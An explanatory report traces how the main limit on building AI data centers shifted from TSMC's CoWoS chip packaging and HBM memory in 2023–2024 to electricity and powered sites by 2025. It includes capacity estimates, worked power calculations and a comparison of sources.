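# How the main limit on AI data-center building moved from chip packaging to electricity, 2023 to 2026

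## What has to be in place before an AI chip can run?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of them, that houses thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Companies have raced to build these sites since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the industry has almost always had one favored explanation for why it could not build faster. In 2023 and 2024 the explanation was a shortage of accelerators, caused by limited capacity at two manufacturing steps. By 2025 many of the same companies said instead that they lacked electricity and buildings supplied with it. In 2026 attention returned to chips, but to different parts of them. Judging these explanations requires knowing what the inputs are, who makes them and how they fit together.

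### From the wafer to the grid

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across on which a factory (a "fab") prints processors. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the circuits, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, does most of the printing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in the *Methodology* for its dataset of chip components that TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers. It also estimates that TSMC shipped about 400,000 wafers from N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer family of processes, in the last quarter of 2025, at about $20,000 each. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic.

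A processor die can't work on its own because it has to exchange data with memory very quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator in 2023, has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes each, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. There is no standard unit for measuring HBM supply. Engineers use gigabytes, factory planners use memory wafers, and Epoch AI uses dollars to match the available market figures, which were about $35 billion for HBM in 2025.

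The next step is packaging. CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is TSMC's method of joining processor dies and memory stacks in one package. TSMC does about 90 percent of all advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but outside estimates usually put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025.

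The packaged accelerator then goes into a server. Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as its contractors, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Nvidia's own H100 server weighs 130 kilograms and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to its manual. It holds eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, network cards and six power supplies. Servers go into racks, which are connected by cables and switches to form a cluster. Nvidia's design guide (Nvidia, 2023) puts four of these servers in a rack, for a total of about 41 kilowatts. Most rented data-center space at the time could supply only about 12 kilowatts per rack, so operators left racks mostly empty or rows half used.

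That mismatch explains why the next stage, the building, is measured in megawatts rather than square meters. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) estimates that power accounts for roughly 90 percent of the cost of rented data centers and space for 10 percent. The hyperscalers, meaning the largest operators such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, build many of their own sites and lease others from specialist landlords. For both kinds of site, the key figure is IT capacity, the power that the servers, switches and storage can draw, excluding cooling and conversion losses. Supporting that capacity takes a lot of equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database explains that its analysts find AI data centers in satellite images by looking for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a substation.

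The last requirement is electric power, measured in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts). A utility usually delivers it over the grid, but some operators generate their own, typically with gas turbines beside the data center, to avoid waiting for a full grid connection.

### The smallest stage sets the pace

Wafers per quarter, dollars of memory and megawatts of building can be compared by converting each to the gigawatts of data center it could equip or supply in a year. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said that one gigawatt of data-center capacity using Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of accelerators, takes about 55,000 3-nanometer (N3) wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At the late-2025 rate of 1.6 million wafers a year, TSMC's entire N3 output would therefore equip about 29 gigawatts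 of Rubin annually. Nobody could have reached that ceiling, since by Patel's account most of those wafers went to Apple in 2025.

With every stage in gigawatts a year, the rule is short:

new computing online = the smallest of (wafers, memory, packaging, servers, buildings, electricity)

The binding constraint is the input whose increase, with all else fixed, would bring more computing online. If, for example, packaging lines can finish 8 gigawatts' worth of accelerators in a year and builders can open 12 gigawatts of sites, then 8 gigawatts come online. Packaging is the binding constraint here, and a thirteenth gigawatt of sites would add nothing. An input can be scarce, expensive or late without being binding, and treating these as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion in reporting on AI. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) makes the same point from the seller's side: "Land, power,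 cooling, networking, and systems must scale in parallel."

Unfinished stock builds up before a bottleneck in production. Fabs and memory makers work to orders placed months earlier, and an idle fab costs nearly as much as a busy one, so the early stages tend to keep producing at their own pace even when the bottleneck can't keep up. Patel, Xie and Wong reported that, in mid-2023, Nvidia had ordered far more H100 wafers than TSMC could package. TSMC held the nearly finished wafers in what the trade calls a die bank until packaging capacity came free. This suited both companies because weak demand for phones and PCs had left TSMC's 5-nanometer lines less than 70 percent full, and Nvidia got a slightly better price for filling them. After the bottleneck, server factories and buildings have spare room and too little to put in it.

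Stock is therefore only a clue to which stage is the bottleneck. Every production line holds some unfinished goods even when it runs perfectly; Epoch AI estimates that a chip spends about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and testing. Companies also hold finished chips for reasons unrelated to packaging or power. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods, and Reuters had reported that about 700,000 of its H200 accelerators were in stock at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for export to China.

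How long a stage remains a bottleneck depends on its lead time, which is the time from ordering an input, or deciding to expand its supply, to having it in use. An order that fits within existing capacity may take a few months to fill, while new capacity can take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for building a chip fab. Patel gives two to three years for a fab and less than a year for a data center, and mentions that Amazon has built one in eight months. Even on Patel's shorter figure, a fab that TSMC approves today cannot relieve a shortage next year, but a data center approved today might.

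The smallest-stage rule ignores stockpiles and substitution. A company with a full die bank can ship more chips this year than this year's wafers would allow. A company short of one input can sometimes use another instead. In 2023 TSMC could use some under-used smartphone packaging equipment for certain CoWoS steps, and Google, unable to get enough TPUs made, has filled some of its data centers with Nvidia's GPUs, according to Patel. Gigawatts are also an imperfect unit because they measure the power that machines draw, not the computation they do. Computation per watt improves by about 1.26 times a year on the trend Epoch AI uses, so a gigawatt of 2026 chips does considerably more computation than a gigawatt of 2023 chips.

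### How many megawatts is a chip?

The power a cluster needs can be calculated by hand, by multiplying the number of chips by three factors. Published figures often differ only in how many of these factors they include. One example is a cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size that several AI companies were racing to build in 2024. The first factor is the chip's maximum draw, which Nvidia's specification gives as 700 watts. The other two come from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a note on how the group calculates the power needs of computing clusters.

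- Chips alone: 100,000 × 700 watts = 70 megawatts
- Servers: 70 megawatts × 1.82 = about 127 megawatts
- Whole site: 127 megawatts × 1.14 = about 145 megawatts

The factor of 1.82 comes from Nvidia's server, which uses 10.2 kilowatts for eight accelerators, or 1,275 watts each. The accelerator itself accounts for 700 of those watts, and the processors, memory, network cards and other parts around it account for the other 575. The factor of 1.14 is the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of specialized AI facilities in the United States in 2023. PUE is the power entering the site divided by the power that the IT equipment uses.

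The result of about 150 megawatts is probably low. Besides servers, a cluster has separate switches, storage and management machines. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, add about 10 percent for these and arrive at roughly 150 megawatts of IT capacity before cooling, though their own components add up to nearer 140. Cooling also needs more power on a hot afternoon than over an average year. For planning, Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of site power to IT power of 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 elsewhere. Applied to 140 megawatts, those ratios would put the whole site at about 170 to 195 megawatts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was among those racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators, and it requested 150 megawatts for its site in Memphis, Tennessee, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'*. That request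 is close to the estimate, but xAI also ran gas turbines there, so the site may have drawn a different amount.

For Nvidia's newer GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates a site's total power by multiplying chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the building. The combined factor is 2.44, so only about two-fifths of the site's power reaches the chips. Epoch AI applies a rounded factor of 2.5 to every AI chip the major makers had sold by the end of 2025 and gets a total of about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand.

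Two reports can therefore give very different power figures for the same cluster and both be correct. The 96 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power. Their average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because some machines are idle or down for maintenance, but the grid connection still has to cover peak demand.

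### Four things that "power" can mean

When a company says that it is short of power, it may mean any of four things, and they have different remedies.

A generation shortage, the most literal kind, means that a region's power plants cannot produce enough electricity. Nationally, this is a less serious problem than headlines suggest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of the country's average generation. But the problem can still be serious for a utility that receives a request for a gigawatt in one county.

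A shortage of grid connection means that electricity exists but cannot reach the site because lines, a substation or a regulator's approval are missing. In Memphis, for example, the industrial park that xAI chose could at first draw only 8 megawatts from a nearby substation, Enlit World reported. The city's utility raised that to 50 megawatts over the summer of 2024, but anything above 100 needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the region. The board approved the 150-megawatt request in November. In January 2025, xAI was running temporary generators while the utility arranged construction of a new substation, at xAI's expense, to deliver those first 150 megawatts, Fortune (2025) reported.

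A data center also needs transformers to step down the voltage between the high-voltage line and the servers, along with switchgear, batteries and backup generators. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Eaton, Legrand and Delta among the suppliers. If a transformer is late, a site cannot run even if it has a signed power contract and a finished building. In a forecast that Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros quoted in March 2024, Musk predicted that step-down transformers would run short next, and electricity only after that.

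The last meaning is a shortage of powered sites, which are finished buildings with working electricity and cooling, ready for servers. A company can lack these even when it has plenty of electricity nearby. Amazon paid $650 million for a data-center campus with up to 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power, so it did not have to wait for generation or transmission. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros expected only the first building, with 48 megawatts, to open in the near term, and thought the full campus would take many years.

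## Why were AI chips scarce in 2023 and 2024, and how far did packaging catch up?

In the summer of 2023, many AI companies had no use for more powered sites because they lacked the chips to fill them. Patel and colleagues reported in July that Nvidia's H100s were sold out until the first quarter of 2024, although Nvidia was raising output to more than 400,000 a quarter. OpenAI had too few accelerators to release its multimodal models or versions of its models that take in longer texts. The processor wafers for more H100s existed, but TSMC could not package them fast enough.

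### Inside an H100

The processor die in an H100 measures 814 square millimeters. This is close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. Six memory sites surround the die. In the common version of the chip, five hold working HBM stacks and the sixth holds blank silicon that keeps the package rigid.

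The difficulty is the wiring between the processor and the memory. Each HBM stack exchanges data over 1,024 parallel lines, against 64 for an ordinary memory module. The lines have to be a few millimeters long, because longer ones would use far more energy per bit. Neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can hold that many connections so close together. CoWoS gets around this by putting a thin slab of silicon, the interposer, underneath all the chips. The interposer does no computing and only carries wires. Assembly goes roughly like this:

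1. TSMC prints the processor dies on one set of wafers. Separately, a memory maker stacks eight memory dies on a controller die and connects them vertically.
2. TSMC makes the interposers on wafers of their own, with fine wiring on the surface and vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, running down through the slab. An interposer has to be bigger than the reticle limit, so TSMC prints it in several adjoining exposures and joins the patterns.
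3. It bonds the processor and the memory stacks side by side onto the interposer. This is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.
4. It attaches the assembled piece to an organic substrate, which has the larger contacts that connect to the server's circuit board.

A mistake at step three or four is expensive because it also wastes everything already on the interposer. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month because interposers are made on wafers, and each wafer yields only a few. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. AMD's MI300, a competitor of the H100, uses an interposer of about 3.5 times the reticle limit, or 3,000 square millimeters, so at most 23 fit on a wafer, and fewer once the round edge is trimmed off.

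### Why packaging ran short and wafers did not

On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that the company had no trouble making the wafers for AI chips, but that CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight and it could not fill all its orders. Even so, TSMC forecast on the same call that its 2023 revenue would fall by about 10 percent, and it cut its planned capital spending toward the bottom of a $32 billion to $36 billion range. Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6 percent of revenue, and the slump in phones and PCs left plenty of wafer capacity free for Nvidia.

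Packaging had no comparable spare capacity. Phones and PCs had never used much CoWoS, and most of the demand for CoWoS and HBM already came from AI, so a slump elsewhere freed up very little. Patel and colleagues estimate that the AI boom had used up all the slack in the first quarter of 2023. The business was also tiny. *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*, a Tom's Hardware article based on the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes, gives an estimate of 8,000 wafers a month for mid-2023. TSMC's N3 lines shipped that many about every two days in late 2025. Nvidia and AMD took 70 to 80 percent of the 8,000, Broadcom took about 10 percent, and some 20 other chip designers shared the rest.

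TSMC had little reason to keep spare packaging lines before the boom. An analyst on the July call recalled that packaging earned less than the company's average margin, and large AI orders came with little warning. Patel and colleagues quote Wei as saying that a customer had phoned within the previous two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS capacity, a request TSMC was still evaluating. Once TSMC decided to expand, it had to wait three to six months for the specialized tools, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce (2024), a Taiwanese market-research firm, reported that J.P. Morgan's analysts also traced the shortage to the interposer. Making its through-silicon vias takes high-precision equipment that suppliers deliver slowly, and TSMC had to stop its existing machines repeatedly for cleaning and inspection.

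Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), the largest of which include ASE and Amkor, could do similar work but had held back. Shilov (2023) relays the analysts' explanation in *TSMC*, an article for the hardware site AnandTech. An OSAT that spoils an ordinary processor loses one chip, while one that spoils a package with four processor dies and eight memory stacks loses hundreds or thousands of dollars. OSATs earned thin margins on such work, so the risk didn't seem worth taking, and they also had to pay for the equipment up front.

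In August 2023 Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's server business, also named packaging as the main bottleneck and denied that Nvidia had misjudged demand or that TSMC was short of wafers, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that month that the company had qualified additional suppliers for steps such as CoWoS and expected supply to grow every quarter through 2024, DIGITIMES reported. TSMC agreed that packaging was the problem, which makes it less likely that Nvidia was blaming a supplier for its own poor forecast. Nvidia's nearly finished wafers were also sitting in TSMC's die bank, which is hard to explain if wafers were in short supply.

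"It is not the shortage of AI chips," TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei in early September 2023, as quoted by Shilov. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity." TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs. Liu called the shortage temporary and expected the company's expansion to relieve it in a year and a half, around March 2025. HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*, citing the same interview, adds that demand had tripled within a year.

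### High-bandwidth memory was short as well

In mid-2023 SK Hynix had more than 95 percent of the market for HBM3, the generation of stacked memory that most H100s used, by Patel and colleagues' estimate. Stacking was the hard part of making it, and SK Hynix had the most practice. Samsung expected to ship HBM3 in the second half of the year. Micron had backed a rival technology until 2018 and was still making the previous generation, with difficulty at the highest speed grade. SK Hynix remained Nvidia's only HBM supplier until March 2024, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post.

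The next obstacle was the amount of silicon that HBM required. Memory makers build HBM from DRAM, the type of memory used in PCs. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) reported that the newest HBM took about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory to yield the same number of bits. Wafers were also in shorter supply after the slump of 2022 and 2023. Micron expected to end its 2024 fiscal year with wafer capacity more than 10 percent below its earlier peak, and it was still cutting its spending on factory equipment. Micron thought its competitors' capacity had shrunk in much the same way. Meanwhile, Nvidia's next generation of accelerators, Blackwell, needed a third more HBM per chip than the one before.

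SK Hynix and Micron sold their HBM well in advance. Clarke's *Micron has also 'sold out' of HBM DRAMs for 2024* reports that SK Hynix's head of HBM sales announced in February 2024 that the year's supply was gone. On March 20 Micron told investors that it had sold out for 2024 and allocated the overwhelming majority of its 2025 supply. On May 2 SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that the company had sold all its HBM for 2024 and almost all for 2025, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM chip orders fully booked; 12-layer HBM3E in Q3*. By March 2025 Micron had no 2025 supply left either, its chief business officer told Reuters, whose story Fidelity published as *Micron forecasts upbeat quarterly revenue on strong AI memory chip demand*.

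These announcements are weaker evidence of a shortage than they sound. Memory makers were agreeing volumes with a few large buyers a year or more ahead, and a supplier that does this can be sold out even when its customers are getting roughly what they want. Kwak's announcement also matters much more than Micron's, since SK Hynix had 46 to 49 percent of the HBM market and Micron 4 to 6 percent, according to the TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware's *HBM supply from SK hynix and Micron sold out until late 2025*.

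Packaging seems to have limited chip supply more than memory did in 2023. If memory had been the tighter limit, TSMC's packaging lines would have stood idle waiting for memory stacks, but Liu and Wei described the opposite. Patel and colleagues, who covered both shortages, also called CoWoS the real bottleneck. The case is less firm for 2024. Wei was still blaming CoWoS that July, but by then TSMC was adding packaging capacity very quickly, and memory may not have been far behind as a limit.

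Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought a separate packaging problem in 2024. Each joins two large processor dies in one package, which would need a very large silicon interposer. Silicon interposers are only about 100 microns thick and may crack or peel as they get larger. Blackwell therefore uses CoWoS-L, a variant in which most of the interposer is organic material and small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring between dies. Too few of the early chips worked. Nvidia told investors in August 2024 that it had changed one of the chip's production masks to raise the yield, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later took the blame for a design flaw. The fix delayed volume shipments until the turn of the year, but the general shortage had begun more than a year before this delay.

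### From 8,000 wafers a month to about 130,000

Nearly all monthly figures for CoWoS capacity are estimates, usually by banks or Taiwanese newspapers, based on information from equipment makers and other suppliers. TSMC gives only growth rates. Wei declined to give a number in July 2023. A year later, according to TrendForce, Jun He, the vice president in charge of packaging, joked at a conference about leaving the numbers out of the slides because customers complained so often.

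The estimates for the later years come from four sources. The hardware site TechPowerUp published late-2024 figures from the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives institutional investors' estimates from June 2026. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) repeats what DigiTimes itself described as market chatter. The most recent figure is in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a September summary of a Taiwanese news report.

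| Date | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 8,000 | Supply-chain estimate | Tom's Hardware, from DigiTimes |
| End of 2023 | 11,000 to 12,000 | Forecasts from mid-2023 | Tom's Hardware; TrendForce |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | Supply-chain estimate | TechPowerUp, from MoneyDJ |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | Outside estimates | Several analysts |
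| End of 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 | Investors' estimate, June 2026 | TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Press estimate, September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plan | AsiaAI.FYI |

On these figures, capacity will have grown about sixteenfold between mid-2023 and the end of 2026. TSMC's official statements also describe rapid growth. In July 2023 the company promised to double capacity in 2024. In July 2024 Wei said that capacity had more than doubled in a year and might double again, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In May 2026 the company forecast growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, as TrendForce reported from Reuters. TrendForce's estimate for the end of 2023 implies that capacity was about 8,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022. Five years of growth at 80 percent would bring it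 to about 150,000. Reaching 200,000 would take growth of about 90 percent a year, which is consistent with TSMC's forecast of "more than 80 percent".

Another official remark fits the outside estimates less well. In August 2026 Jun He said that TSMC had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Three doublings multiply capacity by eight, so 8,000 wafers in mid-2023 would have become at most 64,000 in mid-2026. The outside estimates had TSMC reaching that level at least half a year earlier. Jun He may have been comparing different dates or rounding down, or the estimates may be too high. I would trust the table's direction and rough scale but not rely on any single row.

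The estimates also changed a lot. DigiTimes's mid-2023 report said TSMC would reach 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. Within months, another Taiwanese paper put the 2024 target at 35,000, after a 20 percent increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*. That implies an earlier target of about 29,000, so the two papers had either been counting differently or hearing about different plans.

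A sixteenfold increase in wafers yields a smaller increase in accelerators, because packages have grown. In 2026 TSMC was mass-producing CoWoS packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit. By area, at most 14 of these fit on a wafer, compared with 23 of the MI300's size. For 2028, TSMC plans a package of 14 times the reticle limit, with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. Only five would fit on a wafer, but each would do far more computing than an H100 and draw more power. Wafers per month is therefore a better measure of how much silicon TSMC can package than of how many chips its customers receive.

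### New plants, subcontractors and Intel

Packaging could grow this fast partly because it is easier to expand than chipmaking. Equipment vendors told a Taiwanese paper cited by TrendForce that CoWoS doesn't need the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, costing more than $150 million each, that the most advanced processor lines depend on. TSMC also opened a new packaging plant, Advanced Backend Fab 6 in Zhunan, Taiwan, in June 2023. It had more cleanroom space than all of TSMC's other packaging plants together and room for about a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. Tom's Hardware noted that the plant opened with equipment only for a different method, which stacks dies directly on top of one another. The plant therefore gave TSMC floor space for CoWoS but no immediate CoWoS output.

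TSMC then built more packaging plants and built them faster. By September 2024 it had cut the time needed to build one from three to five years to two years or less, Jun He said. By August 2026 it was running ten. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, including packaging plants, and said that TSMC was building 13 plants for leading-edge chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. TSMC set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items. By comparison, the packaging plant it announced in 2023 was to cost $2.9 billion.

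Tools became harder to get as everyone expanded at once. Buyers waited three to six months in 2023 and at least seven to nine by July 2026, according to Chen, and equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get which orders.

Subcontractors took on a growing share of the work. In mid-2023 Nvidia was already talking to Samsung, Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, about packaging some of its chips, TrendForce reported. UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, began expanding its production of interposers that summer. The OSATs became less cautious once it was clear that the orders would last. Late in 2025 equipment suppliers said ASE, Amkor and UMC were speeding up their expansion, according to Chen and Chen in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Because Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for two years, other customers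 had to compete for the rest or go elsewhere. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, attributed much of ASE's growth to orders that TSMC could not handle. The June 2026 investors' estimate gives the OSATs 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity on top of TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000. The OSATs, which had largely avoided this business three years earlier, would then have between a quarter and a third of the total.

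Intel's EMIB technology connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate beneath their edges, instead of using a large interposer. TSMC's nearest equivalent is CoWoS-L, the variant used in Blackwell. Two of the largest custom accelerators, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU, have adopted EMIB to different degrees, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Intel's newest version supports systems more than six times the reticle limit and should pass 12 times by 2028, which keeps it fairly close to TSMC on size. Intel's American factories also attract some customers, as TrendForce noted in a release carried by the trade publisher I-Connect007. EMIB eases the load on CoWoS lines, but customers still need processor dies, and TSMC makes most of those.

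### Liu's year and a half

Liu's forecast period ended around March 2025, but Wei had effectively withdrawn the forecast by July 2024. Wei told investors that supply would stay tight all through 2025 and said, "I hope in 2025 or 2026 we can reach the balance." In April 2026, however, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described the CoWoS shortage as persistent and found that it had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials. In June, institutional investors put the gap between supply and demand at about 20 percent and expected it to narrow to 10 percent by the end of the year.

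Liu described the same 20 percent gap in September 2023. The estimates suggest that TSMC had increased its packaging capacity about tenfold since then and was still meeting roughly four-fifths of demand.

TSMC built the capacity it had promised. Its capacity in September 2023 was perhaps 10,000 wafers a month, between the 8,000 of midyear and the 11,000 planned for December. If that met 80 percent of demand, full demand was about 12,500. By the end of 2024, TSMC had capacity for 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, around three times the September 2023 demand. If demand had only doubled, capacity would have caught up months earlier than Liu predicted.

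Most of the demand was probably real, because for three years customers kept paying for what TSMC packaged. Some of it may have been exaggerated, since buyers who expect to receive 80 percent of an order have a reason to order more than they need. An analyst asked about this on the July 2023 call, noting how aggressively customers were booking.

TSMC underestimated how long the AI boom would keep accelerating. Liu told analysts in July 2023 that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over the long run. The company then expected revenue from AI server processors to grow by close to 50 percent a year. These processors made up 6 percent of its $15.7 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2023, so growth at that rate would bring them to about $3 billion a quarter by mid-2026. TSMC's high-performance computing segment, which includes AI accelerators and other processors, grew from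 about $7 billion in the second quarter of 2023 to about $26.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Not all of that increase came from AI, but it is more than six times the total quarterly AI revenue implied by TSMC's forecast.

Outside forecasters also underestimated the shortage. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES projected that TSMC would have capacity for 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. It thought a shortage that year was fairly unlikely, because American export controls would reduce sales to China while TSMC, Amkor and others expanded. The current estimate for the end of 2026 is about 50% higher, yet CoWoS was still in short supply. TrendForce now expects the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to assume that packaging will be a bottleneck until at least 2028. Since 2023, forecasters have usually expected relief in one or two years. I think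 the latest forecasts still have some value, since the additions to capacity are now very large, but given this record it makes sense to check what level of demand each one assumes.

### Easing in March, short in September

Accounts of CoWoS supply in 2026 were mixed. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged it "tight but easing." In July, TSMC executive Wei called capacity extremely tight, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In August, Jun He, another TSMC executive, told a conference that the company had not fully met demand, "but we're getting very close." In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported for DigiTimes that CoWoS was still in short supply, along with TSMC's two most advanced families of wafers.

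The accounts differ partly because of the sources' incentives and what they could see. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel's EMIB, and full production lines gave him a good reply to the suggestion that customers were leaving. Jun He was presenting three years of expansion to hardware engineers and had reason to stress progress. DigiTimes relies heavily on supply-chain sources, who see orders and allocations but may not know what a customer would do with more capacity. Pricing offers at least some evidence that the scarcity was real. TSMC was considering a 20 percent price increase for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

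But SemiAnalysis and DigiTimes were mostly answering different questions. A shortage that shrinks from 20 percent to 10 percent has eased but not ended. Packaging capacity can also fall short of customers' orders and still be enough for the chips available to package. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC was deliberately sizing CoWoS capacity to match its limited supply of N3 wafers, since packaging lines with nothing to package would waste money. If they are right, customers could have been short of CoWoS in September even though N3 wafers were the actual limit.

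Chiam and colleagues describe N3 wafers as in short supply in 2026, with TSMC pushing its N3 lines to produce as many as they could. If packaging had still been the binding constraint, unpackaged N3 wafers should have been piling up in the die bank, as H100 wafers did in 2023. A customer that obtained another thousand CoWoS wafers in 2026 would still have had to find the processors to put on them.

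## Why did electricity and powered sites run short by 2025?

As TSMC expanded CoWoS packaging, it increased the amount of new power that AI companies needed each year, and utilities and builders could not expand nearly as fast. An H100 wafer stored in TSMC's die bank uses no electricity, but once TSMC packages the chips and a customer installs them, each needs about 1.45 kilowatts of data-center power for years, including its share of the server, network and cooling.

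### From wafers to gigawatts

A short multiplication gives the power that one year of packaging calls for:

gigawatts per year = wafers per month × 12 × accelerators per wafer × watts per accelerator ÷ 1 billion

The wafer figures here are yearly averages, because capacity kept rising. In 2023, capacity was about 8,000 wafers a month until the middle of the year and 11,000 to 12,000 in December, for an average near 9,000. In 2025, it rose from 35,000 to 40,000 at the start of the year to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end, for an average of about 54,000.

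Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the number of accelerators per wafer. *Compute Forecast*, from the AI forecasting project AI 2027, estimates that the industry made the equivalent of 3 million H100-sized chips in 2023. Dividing by 108,000 wafers gives 28 per wafer. That is plausible, since a wafer fits about 17 whole interposers of the MI300's size and the H100 is a smaller package. The estimate for Blackwell is half that, 14 per wafer, because each package holds two large processor dies.

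As noted above, each H100 accounts for 1,450 watts of a site's power. Nvidia rates each Blackwell chip in a GB200 server at up to 1,200 watts, and multiplying that by Epoch AI's combined factor of 2.44 gives about 2,900 watts.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average CoWoS wafers per month | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| Wafers per year | 108,000 | 648,000 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 28 | 14 |
| Accelerators per year | 3.0 million | 9.1 million |
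| Whole-site watts per accelerator | 1,450 | 2,900 |
| New power needed | 4.4 GW | 26 GW |

On these inputs, the chips on one wafer need about 41 kilowatts whether they are H100s or Blackwells, because a wafer holds half as many Blackwells and each needs twice the power. The sixfold rise in power therefore comes entirely from the sixfold rise in wafers.

Both totals are upper limits because they assume that TSMC ran every line at full capacity, every package worked, and customers bought only Nvidia's leading chip of the year. Sales figures suggest lower numbers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, and the average price of an H100 in 2023 was about $30,700. That revenue would cover at most 1.3 million H100s, needing 1.8 gigawatts, though Nvidia also sold cheaper A100s and other companies made accelerators. In *United States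 Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) also lowered their earlier estimates of electricity use, mainly because newer data showed fewer GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024. An estimate of 2 to 4 gigawatts seems reasonable for 2023.

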